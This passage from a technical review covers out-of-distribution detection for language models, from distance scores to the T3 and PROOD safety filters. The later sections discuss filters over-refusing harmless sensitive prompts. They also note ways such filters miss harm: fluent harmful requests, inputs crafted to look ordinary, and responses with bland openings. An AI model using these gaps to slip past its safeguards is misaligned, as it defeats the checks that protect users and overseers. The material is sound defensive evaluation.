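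Relative Mahalanobis distance needs a further change for text. On images, the background Gaussian is fitted to the same training data with the labels ignored. The text has no labels, so this background would be identical to the in-distribution (ID) Gaussian, and every text would score zero. The team fitted the background to 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of web pages. For the output score, they used summaries that the model itself wrote for those pages. This requires no reference summaries, and the background then includes the flaws in the model's writing on unfamiliar text.

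Given two sets of examples, one can also train a classifier to tell them apart. Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on BBC and web embeddings and used its logit for "web" as the OOD score. They show that relative distance reduces to a linear score of this kind if the two Gaussians have the same covariance, because the quadratic terms cancel.

A linear score can go badly wrong on the far side of the ID data. Suppose embeddings have one dimension, with ID texts around 0 and web texts around 4, both with variance 1. The relative distance of a text at $z$ is

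$$z^2 - (z-4)^2 = 8z - 16.$$

A text at −5 is five standard deviations from the ID mean, but it scores −56, so it looks much more familiar than a typical ID text, which scores −16. If the web texts have variance 16 instead, the text at −5 scores about 20 and a typical ID text scores −1, so the typical ID text correctly looks more familiar. A separate covariance matrix for a broad background therefore gives some protection that the linear classifier lacks.

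### Results on summarisation

All three scores detected unfamiliar text far better than perplexity, which had an AUROC of only 0.424 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. These are Ren and colleagues' results for the BBC summariser:

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 publishers | Reddit | Forum | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, plain distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
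| Input, relative distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Input, classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Output, plain distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output, relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Output, classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Every score easily separates conversations and Reddit stories from BBC articles. CNN and Daily Mail articles share the most words and phrases with BBC articles, and the plain input distance detected them only moderately better than chance. The relative distance and the classifier have an advantage on these articles because they use web pages as examples of other text, and a broad web collection probably includes news from other publishers.

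Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test on CNN and Daily Mail with the same kind of model and obtained similar AUROCs for five of the six scores. The exception was plain output distance, which reached 0.627, compared with 0.944 in the earlier study. The nearest-neighbour score on inputs also fell, from 0.887 to 0.543. They appear to have fitted their output Gaussian to model-generated text instead of reference summaries, which might explain the lower AUROC for plain output distance. Neither paper tests this, so the earlier study's strong result for that score needs some caution.

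Despite its near-perfect ranking, the classifier gives similar scores to news from other publishers and casual dialogue, whereas the relative distance places the news between BBC articles and dialogue. This gradation is useful to an operator who wants to keep the summaries of CNN articles. The output classifier was also a poorer guide to summary quality, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.213 with human ratings, compared with 0.385 for the relative output distance.

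Distances can also show which part of a text looks unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and recomputed the score. In an article scraped from the web together with some tweets, removing a tweet made the article look more familiar, and removing a sentence of the main text made it look less familiar.

### Why legal text looks familiar

The same scores were less successful on translation. The table gives AUROCs for the input embeddings and each test set's overlap with the training data. To measure overlap, Ren and colleagues calculated the share of distinct words in each test set that also occur in the training data, did the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and took the geometric mean of the four shares.

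| Test set | Overlap | Plain distance | Relative distance | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 7.7% | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 |
| News discussions, 2015 (development set) | 5.1% | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.904 |
| News, 2014 | 4.9% | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.864 |
| News discussions, 2015 (test set) | 4.6% | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.904 |
| Medicine | 4.3% | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| Information technology | 4.0% | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.928 |
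| Koran | 2.8% | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.963 |
| Subtitles | 2.8% | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| Reddit comments | 2.5% | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 |

On legal text, nearly every score was at or below chance, including the output distances, perplexity and two separate models that estimate translation quality. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because legal text is close to the training data on the surface. Its overlap with the training data is 7.7%, close to the 8.3% for held-out text from the training distribution, and its single-word overlap is higher (48.8% compared with 45.4%).

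The other test sets fit this account. The relative distance had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.87 on the four with overlaps of 4.3% to 5.1%, and at least 0.94 on the four with lower overlap. With only nine test sets, this evidence is suggestive at best. The detector failed on legal text largely because researchers labelled the text OOD for coming from a different source, even though the model translated it well.

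The choice of background made little difference on eight of the nine sets. Replacing ParaCrawl, a web collection of translated sentences, with single sentences from C4 changed the relative distance's AUROC on those sets by 0.05 or less. On law, the AUROC fell from 0.389 to 0.269, so legal sentences looked even more familiar than before.

### What an average can hide

Hofmann and colleagues object to mean pooling itself, because very different sets of token vectors can have the same average. In their example, each text has two tokens with two features each. An ID text has one token near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), while an OOD text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both average to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can separate them.

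Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the average with attention pooling, which gives more weight to some tokens than to others. A learned vector $w$, the query, is compared with each token vector $h_s$ by a dot product. The method then averages these dot products, with larger weights for the larger ones:

$$a_w = \sum_{s} \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot h_s)}{\sum_{r}\exp(\beta\, w\cdot h_r)}\;(w\cdot h_s).$$

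The number $\beta$ controls how uneven the weights are. At $\beta = 0$ all tokens count equally, so the result is the mean dot product. As $\beta$ grows, the result approaches the largest dot product in the text. Intermediate values of $\beta$ give results between the mean and the maximum, which have opposite weaknesses as summaries of token probabilities.

With the query $w = (1, 1)$, the example works out as follows:

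| Text | Dot products | Result at $\beta = 0$ | Result at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 2 and −2 | 0 | 1.93 |
| OOD | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

(In their own experiment on this example, Hofmann and colleagues measured similarity by distance instead of dot products, which works better in two dimensions.)

AP-OOD computes the same quantity for the tokens of all training texts together, $\tilde a_w$, and adds up the squared differences over $M$ queries:

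$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(a_{w_j} - \tilde a_{w_j}\big)^2.$$

In the example, this is about 0 for the ID text and 3.7 for the OOD text. If $\beta$ is zero, there are as many queries as features, and all texts have the same length, suitable queries turn $d^2$ into the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The method learns the queries by making the average $d^2$ of ID texts small. Setting every query to zero would achieve this, so a second term in the loss rewards longer query vectors. The full version can combine several queries in each term of the sum.

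### Attention pooling on real text

The gains were large for summarisation and modest for translation. The table gives FPR95, the share of OOD texts accepted as ID, averaged over four OOD datasets for summarisation and eight for translation. Deep SVDD trains a small network to map familiar texts into a small sphere.

| Score | Summarisation, input | Summarisation, output | Translation, input | Translation, output |
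|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | – | 63.2% | – | 77.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 39.7% | 41.5% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 60.6% | 39.0% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Deep SVDD | 27.8% | 32.3% | 83.1% | 85.7% |
| AP-OOD | 4.7% | 16.3% | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| *Trained with web text as outliers:* | | | | |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 22.8% | 8.7% | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| Logistic regression | 1.0% | 1.9% | 55.3% | 56.2% |
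| AP-OOD | 0.1% | 0.7% | 49.4% | 51.3% |

AP-OOD's headline result on summarisation is a reduction in the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted, from 27.84% with Deep SVDD to 4.67%. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the hardest of the four datasets, AP-OOD accepted 12.9% and Deep SVDD accepted 74.2%. The best result on translation is a reduction from 77.08% to 70.37%, so AP-OOD still accepted most of the unfamiliar sentences. Sentences contain far fewer tokens than articles, which may leave less information for attention pooling to recover.

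An ablation suggests that the uneven weights produce the gain. With $\beta$ fixed at zero, AP-OOD accepted 58.6% of OOD articles on average, more than the plain Mahalanobis distance, so learning the queries did not help by itself. At $\beta = 0.25$, it accepted 4.0%.

Average AUROC changes little for $\beta$ between 0.25 and 2, and Hofmann and colleagues describe the method as relatively insensitive to $\beta$ in this range. However, the share of CNN and Daily Mail articles it accepted rose from 11.1% to 63.3% over the same range. They also chose $\beta$ by testing each setting on web text as OOD data, so the version "without outliers" still needs outliers for tuning, though not for training.

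The logistic regression in the lower part of the table uses mean-pooled embeddings, yet with 10,000 web texts as outliers it accepted only 1.0% of OOD articles. On CNN and Daily Mail, its AUROC was 0.995. The average must therefore have contained nearly everything needed to recognise those articles. The plain Mahalanobis distance failed because it could not separate the differences in the average that mattered from those that didn't, as in the earlier example with 500 uninformative directions. The two-token example shows a real weakness of averaging, but this was evidently not the main problem on these articles.

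The team also inspected the attention weights on unfamiliar texts and found it hard to trace a high score to one or a few tokens, so the weights do not suggest that the method searches for a few odd words.

### Mathematical answers

Mathematics poses a different problem, because answers from unrelated fields consist of the same few symbols. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of $1+3$ and $\int_1^3 x\,dx$ in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*. The first is primary school arithmetic and the second is calculus, but both equal 4. If a model writes only the final answer, its output embeddings for the two questions may be almost the same.

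They measured how common such repetition is. Samples of mathematical answers averaged 5,422 tokens but contained only 58 of the 32,000 different tokens in the model's vocabulary, while translation samples of about the same size contained 1,959.

Embeddings of the questions also cause problems. In a small test with SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model, the sum 2+3+4 had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with 8−0+9 and 0.83 with a product of powers of $x$ and $y$. The embeddings evidently reflected how the expressions were written more than the mathematics needed to solve them. Wang and colleagues then treated each of five fields of mathematics in turn as ID and the other four as OOD. The Mahalanobis distance on question embeddings gave AUROCs from 0.38 to 0.89, depending on the pair of fields. Embeddings of the worked solutions, which are longer than the questions, gave results about as erratic, from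 0.40 to 0.92.

Their solution is to follow the embedding through the network. At each layer $l$, they average the vectors of the output tokens and compute the Mahalanobis distance $f_l$ from the ID texts at the same layer. The trajectory score is the average change between neighbouring layers:

$$S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lvert f_l - f_{l-1}\rvert.$$

Here are three invented texts in a network with three such steps:

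| Distances at successive layers | Final distance | Trajectory score |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 11, 12 | 12 | 1.3 |
| 10, 30, 15, 12 | 12 | 12.7 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0 |

The first two texts end at the same distance, but the second text's distance changes much less steadily across the layers, and it gets a higher trajectory score. The score misses the third text, which is far from the familiar texts at every layer but scores zero because its distance never changes.

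Wang and colleagues support the method with a theorem that if all trajectories end at the same point, the trajectories of different texts are more likely to differ in how much they change along the way. The theorem assumes that the embeddings at different layers are independent and drawn uniformly from an unbounded space. No uniform distribution exists on such a space, and the embeddings are not independent because each layer of a language model builds on the one before, so the theorem does little to support the method.

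The better evidence comes from Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on simple arithmetic word problems. Its embeddings changed little until about the 20th of 32 layers. The changes then grew, but they soon became small again on familiar problems and stayed large on unfamiliar ones. The team interprets this to mean that the model has largely worked out a familiar problem by then and only makes small adjustments.

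Detection followed the same pattern. The far-OOD questions came from the five fields of harder mathematics, and the near-OOD questions from five other collections of word problems. The figures are average AUROCs:

| Score | Llama-2-7B, far | Llama-2-7B, near | GPT-2 XL, far | GPT-2 XL, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.787 | 0.601 | 0.705 | 0.671 |
| Perplexity | 0.856 | 0.594 | 0.808 | 0.737 |
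| Input distance | 0.759 | 0.603 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| Output distance | 0.749 | 0.445 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| Trajectory score | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

On near-OOD questions with Llama-2-7B, the trajectory score reached 0.926, while every other score was close to chance. A version that smooths the trajectory did slightly better on far-OOD questions with GPT-2 XL (0.965). But it scored only 0.570 on near-OOD questions with Llama-2-7B, even though the team reported the best of five smoothing settings.

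All of these results use one small ID dataset, with 360 questions for training and 240 for testing. Wang and colleagues repeated each test on 1,000 random samples, but only the OOD questions changed between samples. The small margins of error they report therefore don't measure how the score would vary with other ID questions.

It is also unclear how much the score measures novelty rather than difficulty, since the team counted a dataset as OOD if it exceeded the base model's abilities. The score correlated only weakly with whether individual answers were right (Kendall's $\tau$ of about 0.16 for Llama-2-7B), although this was roughly twice the best value for any other method. The team also reported success on multiple-choice questions, where the answers are even more alike.

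### Fine-tuning and model size

How well any distance score works depends on the model that produces the embeddings. According to Liu and colleagues, Uppaal and colleagues (2023) found that RoBERTa could recognise far-OOD text almost perfectly without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the ID task raised accuracy on that task but gradually made OOD detection worse.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the same holds for LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They used the same tests as for the energy score, with other datasets as far-OOD data for film reviews and newsgroup posts, and held-out request types as near-OOD data for banking and travel requests. The AUROCs below are for models without fine-tuning. Cosine distance compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths.

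| Model size | Newsgroups, Mahalanobis | Newsgroups, cosine | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.887 |
| 13B | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.942 | 0.922 |
| 30B | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| 65B | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.976 |

Even the smallest model separated newsgroup posts from other texts almost perfectly, so larger models had little room to improve. On banking and travel requests, the largest model was clearly the best, although the 30B model was no better than the 13B one on some tests. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known travel requests, cosine distance wrongly accepted 73.8% of unknown ones with the 7B model and 7.6% with the 65B model.

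Liu and colleagues take the good results of cosine distance as a sign that LLaMA's embeddings point in many different directions. Embeddings from BERT and similar models are known to crowd into a narrow cone, which gives any two texts a high cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The Mahalanobis distance is less affected because it first subtracts the mean, here (10, 0), which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), two vectors that point in opposite directions. If embeddings already spread evenly in all directions, subtracting the mean adds little, and the two distances should perform similarly.

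They do perform similarly in these tests, which fits the explanation but does not prove it. The results without fine-tuning do not support the broader claim that cosine distance is the best detector. Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC in ten of the 16 combinations of model and ID dataset, and cosine distance had the higher AUROC in five.

Cosine distance has a clearer advantage when ID examples are scarce. When the model was fine-tuned on one film-review sentence per class, cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.500 for Mahalanobis distance. A single example per class shows no variation within the class, so the covariance matrix that Mahalanobis distance uses cannot be estimated.

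The effect of fine-tuning seems to depend on the training objective. Earlier studies added a classification layer and trained the model to choose a class. Liu and colleagues instead trained LLaMA to write the name of the class, which is closer to what it learned in pre-training. They report that this largely avoids the deterioration seen in RoBERTa and considerably improves near-OOD detection. Similarly, a vision transformer became much better at separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning. A pre-trained model may already separate banking requests from film reviews, but it is less likely to separate different types of banking request until it learns the task.

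Near-perfect detection by an untuned model also depends on a narrow ID set. Hofmann and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a small decoder, with its own broad training data as ID. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.678 on five kinds of unfamiliar text, compared with 0.776 for perplexity, and it ranked posts from the forum 4chan as more familiar than the training data. AP-OOD raised the average to 0.867 but accepted 91.5% of company annual reports as ID.

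### Where near-OOD text remains hard

Translation shows most clearly how much is still missing. AP-OOD had its best input results there after training on 100,000 web sentences as outliers, yet the share of OOD sentences it accepted varied enormously:

| OOD sentences | AUROC | Accepted as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Koran | 0.980 | 11.6% |
| Information technology | 0.974 | 16.9% |
| Subtitles | 0.954 | 29.3% |
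| News discussions, 2015 (test set) | 0.919 | 49.5% |
| News, 2014 | 0.899 | 63.2% |
| Medicine | 0.813 | 79.8% |
| Law | 0.603 | 95.9% |

On the 2014 news, the detector has an AUROC of 0.90 but again misses more than half of the OOD inputs. Without outliers from the web, it accepted 91.1% of the Koran inputs, and adding them helped a great deal. On medicine, however, they raised the share accepted from 61.6% to 79.8%. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the outliers determine where the detector sets the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text, which may be in the wrong place if the outliers differ from the texts it later receives.

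Some of these errors are probably unavoidable for a detector that scores one sentence at a time. "The minister will speak on Tuesday" could come from the training data or from any of the news test sets, and there is no way to tell which from the sentence alone. A larger model or a better way of pooling its tokens cannot fix this, but a longer passage from the same source might.

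## What counts as in-distribution for a model trained on the web

Researchers usually test OOD detection on text by treating a narrow dataset, such as BBC articles or banking requests, as in-distribution. A general language model has no such obvious reference set. Its training text mixes news, recipes, court rulings, code and forum arguments. Developers often keep this text secret, so an operator can't check whether a prompt resembles anything in it, though most prompts probably do.

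In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied whether monitors detect harmful behaviour in situations that developers did not foresee. They had difficulty finding failures that were truly OOD for existing models, because those models have trained on vast safety datasets. Their benchmark therefore includes its own restricted training set, which fixes what counts as in-distribution.

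### Four possible references

An operator can measure familiarity against the pre-training data, the fine-tuning data, the intended task or a set of approved inputs. Suppose a law firm runs an assistant built on a general model, and a user asks how long to simmer a tomato sauce:

| Reference | Verdict on the cooking question |
|---|---|
| Pre-training data from the web | ID |
| Fine-tuning data, legal documents only | OOD |
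| Fine-tuning data, legal documents and general chat | ID |
| Intended task, legal advice | OOD |
| Approved inputs, a list of legal questions | OOD |
| Approved inputs, a broad list of harmless prompts | ID |

The model will probably answer the cooking question well, because the web is full of recipes. If OOD means an input is too unfamiliar for the output to be trusted, the question is in-distribution. The firm may still want to reject it, because the assistant is not meant to give cooking advice.

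Fine-tuning data are a convenient reference for an operator who has them. Zhang and colleagues use them as the ID data in their likelihood ratio, with the pre-trained model as the comparison. But as the table shows, adding general chat to the fine-tuning set changes which inputs count as in-distribution, even if the assistant's purpose stays the same.

The intended task is closer to what the firm cares about, but it is a description rather than a sample of text, so a detector cannot compute a distance from it directly. A list of approved inputs provides examples to compare against. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard*, a commercial filter, can forward only prompts that resemble phrases on an allowed list. The documentation's example for coding questions uses four phrases, such as "write code" and "debug this function", and a similarity threshold of 0.60. A filter with a short list may misjudge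 borderline cases such as "Can a restaurant stop a former chef from using its recipes?", which is a legal question but shares many words with cooking questions.

### Class names as the reference for images

Vision researchers met the same problem with CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-caption pairs to give an image and its description similar feature vectors. Most ordinary photographs resemble something in that collection. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines ID by a list of class names, and explicitly not by the pre-training data. If the list contains only car models, a photograph of a dog is OOD even though CLIP's training data includes many dogs.

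Their score, maximum concept matching (MCM), needs only the names. CLIP converts the phrase "this is a photo of a" followed by each class name into a vector. If $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector for class $i$, the score is

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau)}.$$

Ming and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 1 in most tests, which is high for similarities that cannot exceed 1. As with ODIN, the score then depends mainly on the average gap between the top class and the others. Suppose an ID image and an OOD image are each compared with ten classes, and both have a top similarity of 0.30. The other nine similarities are 0.20 for the ID image and 0.28 for the OOD image. The top similarity cannot distinguish the images, but the MCM score is 0.109 for the ID image and 0.102 for the OOD image.

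Detection depended heavily on the class list. With the same CLIP model and photographs of plants, scenes and textures as OOD data, MCM accepted 0.08% of the OOD images when the list contained car models, 32.6% when it contained 100 ImageNet classes, and 42.7% when it contained all 1,000. On the full list, using labeled images to train a linear classifier on CLIP's features, with the energy score, lowered the share to 35.9%.

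### Known requests in a dialogue system

A customer-service system also has a list of requests it can handle. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could recognise requests missing from such a list. They used three public datasets and three of their own, from banking, insurance and telecommunications. In each dataset, they treated half of the request types as known and the rest as OOD. These are near-OOD inputs, because an unlisted banking request sounds much like a listed one.

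GPT-4o had to choose one of the known types or an extra option called "fallback". In one version it saw only the names of the types, and in another it also saw ten examples of each. In a hybrid version, a small classifier proposed a known type and GPT-4o accepted or rejected the proposal. The baseline was the same classifier with a confidence threshold of 0.9. The table gives the F1 score on known requests (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the share of unknown requests caught:

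| Method | BANKING77, known F1 | BANKING77, unknown caught | CLINC150, known F1 | CLINC150, unknown caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with threshold | 0.927 | 42.5% | 0.959 | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, names only | 0.772 | 66.0% | 0.885 | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o, names and ten examples | 0.906 | 54.9% | 0.948 | 87.1% |
| Hybrid, balanced instructions | 0.930 | 62.7% | 0.958 | 96.8% |
| Hybrid, sceptical instructions | 0.897 | 84.0% | 0.905 | 99.4% |

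On BANKING77, the examples helped GPT-4o sort known requests but made it miss more unknown ones. More sceptical instructions had much the same effect as a stricter threshold. They raised the share of unknown requests it caught from 62.7% to 84.0% but made it somewhat less accurate on known ones. An operator can adjust a numerical threshold more finely than a paragraph of instructions.

GPT-4o's undisclosed training data may have included the public datasets. Its results on the private datasets reduce this worry, because it detected 81% to 85% of unknown requests there from the names alone. Detection still got harder as the list of known types grew, as Huang and Li found for images. When Sali and Toraman increased the number of known types in CLINC150 from 37 to 112, the F1 score for separating known from unknown requests fell from 0.876 to 0.786 with names only, and from 0.974 to 0.933 with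 the balanced hybrid.

The list of request types can also be faulty. Sali and Toraman attribute the weaker results on BANKING77 partly to misleading names and examples that fit more than one type. In such cases, even a person might not know whether a request fits a type on the list.

### A reference set of safe prompts

A general assistant has no short list of permitted tasks. *Trust The Typical*, the safety filter mentioned earlier, uses about 40,000 harmless prompts as its reference and flags prompts that are unlike them. Ganguly and colleagues call the method T3. It has three steps:

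1. Three text encoders each convert a prompt into a vector of length 1.
2. For each encoder, T3 computes four statistics from the prompt's nearest neighbours.
3. A density model fitted only to safe prompts judges how unusual the resulting 12 numbers are. It is either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around its training examples.

The four statistics come from image research. Let $X$ be a set of $m$ reference prompts, $Y$ a batch of $n$ test prompts, and $B_k(z; Z)$ the ball around $z$ that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the set $Z$. Two of the statistics for a test prompt $y$ are

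$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{km}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[y \in B_k(x_i; X)\big], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[x_i \in B_k(y; Y)\big].$$

Density counts the reference balls that contain the test prompt, and recall counts the reference prompts inside the test prompt's own ball. Precision is 1 if density is above zero and 0 otherwise, and coverage is computed from recall in the same way. Precision and coverage give the density model a convenient yes-or-no signal but no new information.

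Recall and coverage depend on which other prompts are in the test batch. Suppose the embeddings are one-dimensional and $k = 1$, with reference prompts at 0, 1 and 3. A harmful prompt at 10 has a density of zero. If the batch also contains prompts at 0.4 and 10.5, the harmful prompt's nearest neighbour is 0.5 away, its ball contains no reference prompts, and its recall is zero. If the other prompts are instead at 0.4 and 0.9, its ball has a radius of 9.1 and contains two of the three reference prompts, so its recall is 0.67.

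Two of T3's four statistics depend on the batch, which matters because a benchmark tests many similar harmful prompts together, while a real service may receive one among thousands of ordinary prompts. In an ablation on four benchmarks, T3 had an FPR95 of 0.1% to 1.6% with all four statistics, but 21% to 35% with only precision and density, which do not depend on the batch. Ganguly and colleagues also ran T3 during live text generation, where it added at most 6% to the running time, but they did not measure detection in that experiment.

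### Results and false alarms

The table gives FPR95 on six collections of toxic or hateful text. DuoGuard and PolyGuard are models trained to recognise harmful text, and Perspective API is a commercial toxicity service.

| Collection | T3 with SVM | DuoGuard | PolyGuard | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 17.2% | 67.4% | 54.5% | 14.1% |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 61.7% | 22.2% | 10.7% |
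| HASOC | 18.6% | 82.3% | 52.1% | 40.6% |
| HatEval | 4.1% | 81.2% | 25.9% | 40.7% |
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 75.2% | 53.2% | 51.7% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7% | 91.1% | 53.8% | 51.1% |

Ganguly and colleagues highlight the 2.0% on OffensEval, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard, which they call the best baseline. PolyGuard and Perspective API both did better than DuoGuard on OffensEval, but Perspective API's figure is still about 26 times as high as the 2.0%.

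The paper defines these percentages as the share of safe prompts flagged, but its figures fit the opposite convention, the share of harmful prompts missed. One test used 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, and its FPR95 of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. Another used 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, and its FPR95 of 22.17% matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. If the same holds for OffensEval, T3 missed 2.0% of offensive texts at a threshold that flags 5% of safe prompts. This would still be a strong result, but it would not show that T3 raises few false alarms. The AUROCs are the same under either convention.

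The question matters most for over-refusal, where a filter blocks harmless prompts that touch on sensitive subjects. Ganguly and colleagues tested this on OR-Bench, the source of the 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts. The Gaussian version of T3 had an FPR95 of 22.2%, against 14.8% for the safety model LlamaGuard and 43.5% for DuoGuard. If FPR95 here means the share of toxic prompts missed when 95% of safe prompts are let through, it does not measure over-refusal. T3's better version and DuoGuard had nearly the same AUROC, at 0.934 and 0.931.

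For this test, the team also fitted T3 to 3,500 other safe prompts from OR-Bench. The result therefore shows how well T3 works when it is fitted to examples of the sensitive but harmless prompts it will receive, but not how well it would work on them with the general reference set.

The older OOD scores did badly in these experiments, but at least one, relative Mahalanobis distance, was unlikely to work as the team set it up. They fitted one Gaussian to a random subset of the safe prompts and the background Gaussian to all of them. The two Gaussians are nearly identical, so the distances almost cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Ren and colleagues had avoided this problem by fitting the background Gaussian to web pages.

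### Harm or a difference in source

In the toxicity tests, the safe prompts came from collections of chatbot instructions, while the harmful texts came from other datasets, including tweets and online comments. A detector that flagged every tweet, offensive or not, would score very well. Researchers made a related mistake in image benchmarks contaminated with known objects, where they labelled images by dataset instead of content. A fairer toxicity test would include harmless tweets from the same dataset among the safe texts.

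The tests on specialised subjects have the same weakness. T3 detected harmful coding prompts with an AUROC of 0.996, but it compared them with safe prompts on general subjects, so the score may partly reflect the difference in subject. On WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and harmful prompts, a prompt counted as harmful if it had a harmful label or an adversarial style. Harmless prompts in an adversarial style therefore counted as harmful, and a filter could raise its score by recognising style.

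When the in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples came from the same source, detection sometimes did no better than chance. On hh-rlhf, a dataset of paired chatbot responses in which people preferred one to the other, every method had an AUROC of about 0.5. This is an unusually hard test because the responses in a pair may differ by a single word and the "safe" ones contain profanity. The appendix lists hh-rlhf as a fourth source of T3's own reference prompts, but the main text names only three and states that the reference data contain nothing toxic.

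Two results suggest that T3 detects more than a change of source. On OR-Bench, where the safe and toxic prompts came from the same benchmark, T3 still reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. It also reached 0.98 on harmful prompts written to look like innocent questions, but that test had only 46 such prompts and no harmless questions in the same style, so T3 may have detected the style. OR-Bench is the better guide to how well T3 detects harm, and T3's results there are well below those on OffensEval.

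With a four-billion-parameter embedding model as the encoder, the SVM version's FPR95 on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to 41.1%. A larger encoder should represent meaning at least as well, so the original result may depend on particular features of the smaller encoders.

### Unusual prompts and harmful prompts

Whether a prompt is OOD depends on the reference distribution, and web training data includes plenty of threats, scams and insults. A harmful prompt is therefore not necessarily OOD, although Ganguly and colleagues call adversarial prompts OOD by definition. A request for help reading a partner's private messages, for example, is harmful but uses everyday words. Harmless prompts can also be unusual, such as a garbled error message pasted into a chat.

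Harmful requests can look ordinary when measured by plain Mahalanobis distance. With the same kind of safe reference data, this method had an AUROC of 0.73 on OffensEval but only 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct, two collections of harmful requests. Most of those requests scored as more typical than most safe prompts, possibly because the safe collections are very varied while the harmful requests are conventionally worded. T3 corrected much of this, reaching about 0.96 on AdvBench. On five other collections of harmful requests, the SVM version of T3 had AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.86, and DuoGuard did better on three of them.

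Perplexity filters rely on the same assumption in a simpler form. They block a prompt if a language model assigns its tokens too low a probability. This can catch an attack that contains a string of meaningless characters, but it lets fluent harmful requests through and may block harmless prompts written in unusual notation. Attackers can also design inputs to look ordinary, so a filter that catches existing attacks may fail once attackers know how it works.

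Unusualness is a much better guide to whether a prompt is on topic. Ganguly and colleagues report that nearly all methods did extremely well when mathematics was the reference and subjects such as philosophy or cooking were OOD. These methods included older scores that had failed on harmful prompts. The law firm could probably use such a detector to turn away the question about tomato sauce.

### Reading the response as well

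A prompt can be ambiguous on its own. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) gives the example "How can I kill a child", which may be a violent request or a question about stopping a child process in an operating system. The model's response usually shows which meaning it has taken.

PROOD starts from a named category of unwanted input, such as "harmful or illegal" or "impossible to answer". A language model writes 200 prompts that fit the label and 200 that do not, and the target model answers all of them. PROOD joins the embeddings of each prompt and its response into one vector $Z$, fits a Gaussian to each group, and scores a new pair by

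$$\Lambda(Z) = \log\frac{p_{\text{fits}}(Z)}{p_{\text{does not fit}}(Z)}.$$

A full covariance matrix is useless with so few examples, and a version of Tint that used one had an F1 score of zero on all three benchmarks. Tint therefore keeps only the variance of each entry and the covariance between matching entries of the prompt and response.

On AdvBench, PROOD had an F1 score of 0.934, compared with 0.871 for COOD, a similar detector that uses only the prompt. PROOD also detected questions that need live data or outside tools with an AUROC of 0.991. "What's the weather right now in Berlin?" is an ordinary question, but a model without internet access cannot answer it reliably. In both tests, the ordinary prompts again came from a different dataset than the prompts to be detected. On OR-Bench, which supplied both kinds of prompt, PROOD scored 0.927 and GPT-4 without a separate detector scored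 0.911.

If the target model refuses many harmful requests, the response may help simply because PROOD can learn to recognise the wording of a refusal. PROOD would then mostly catch requests that the model already declines. Tint does not report results for refusals and full answers separately. To save time, PROOD reads at most 20 tokens of the response and accepts the prompt if it has not reached a decision by then, so a harmful answer with a bland opening could get through.

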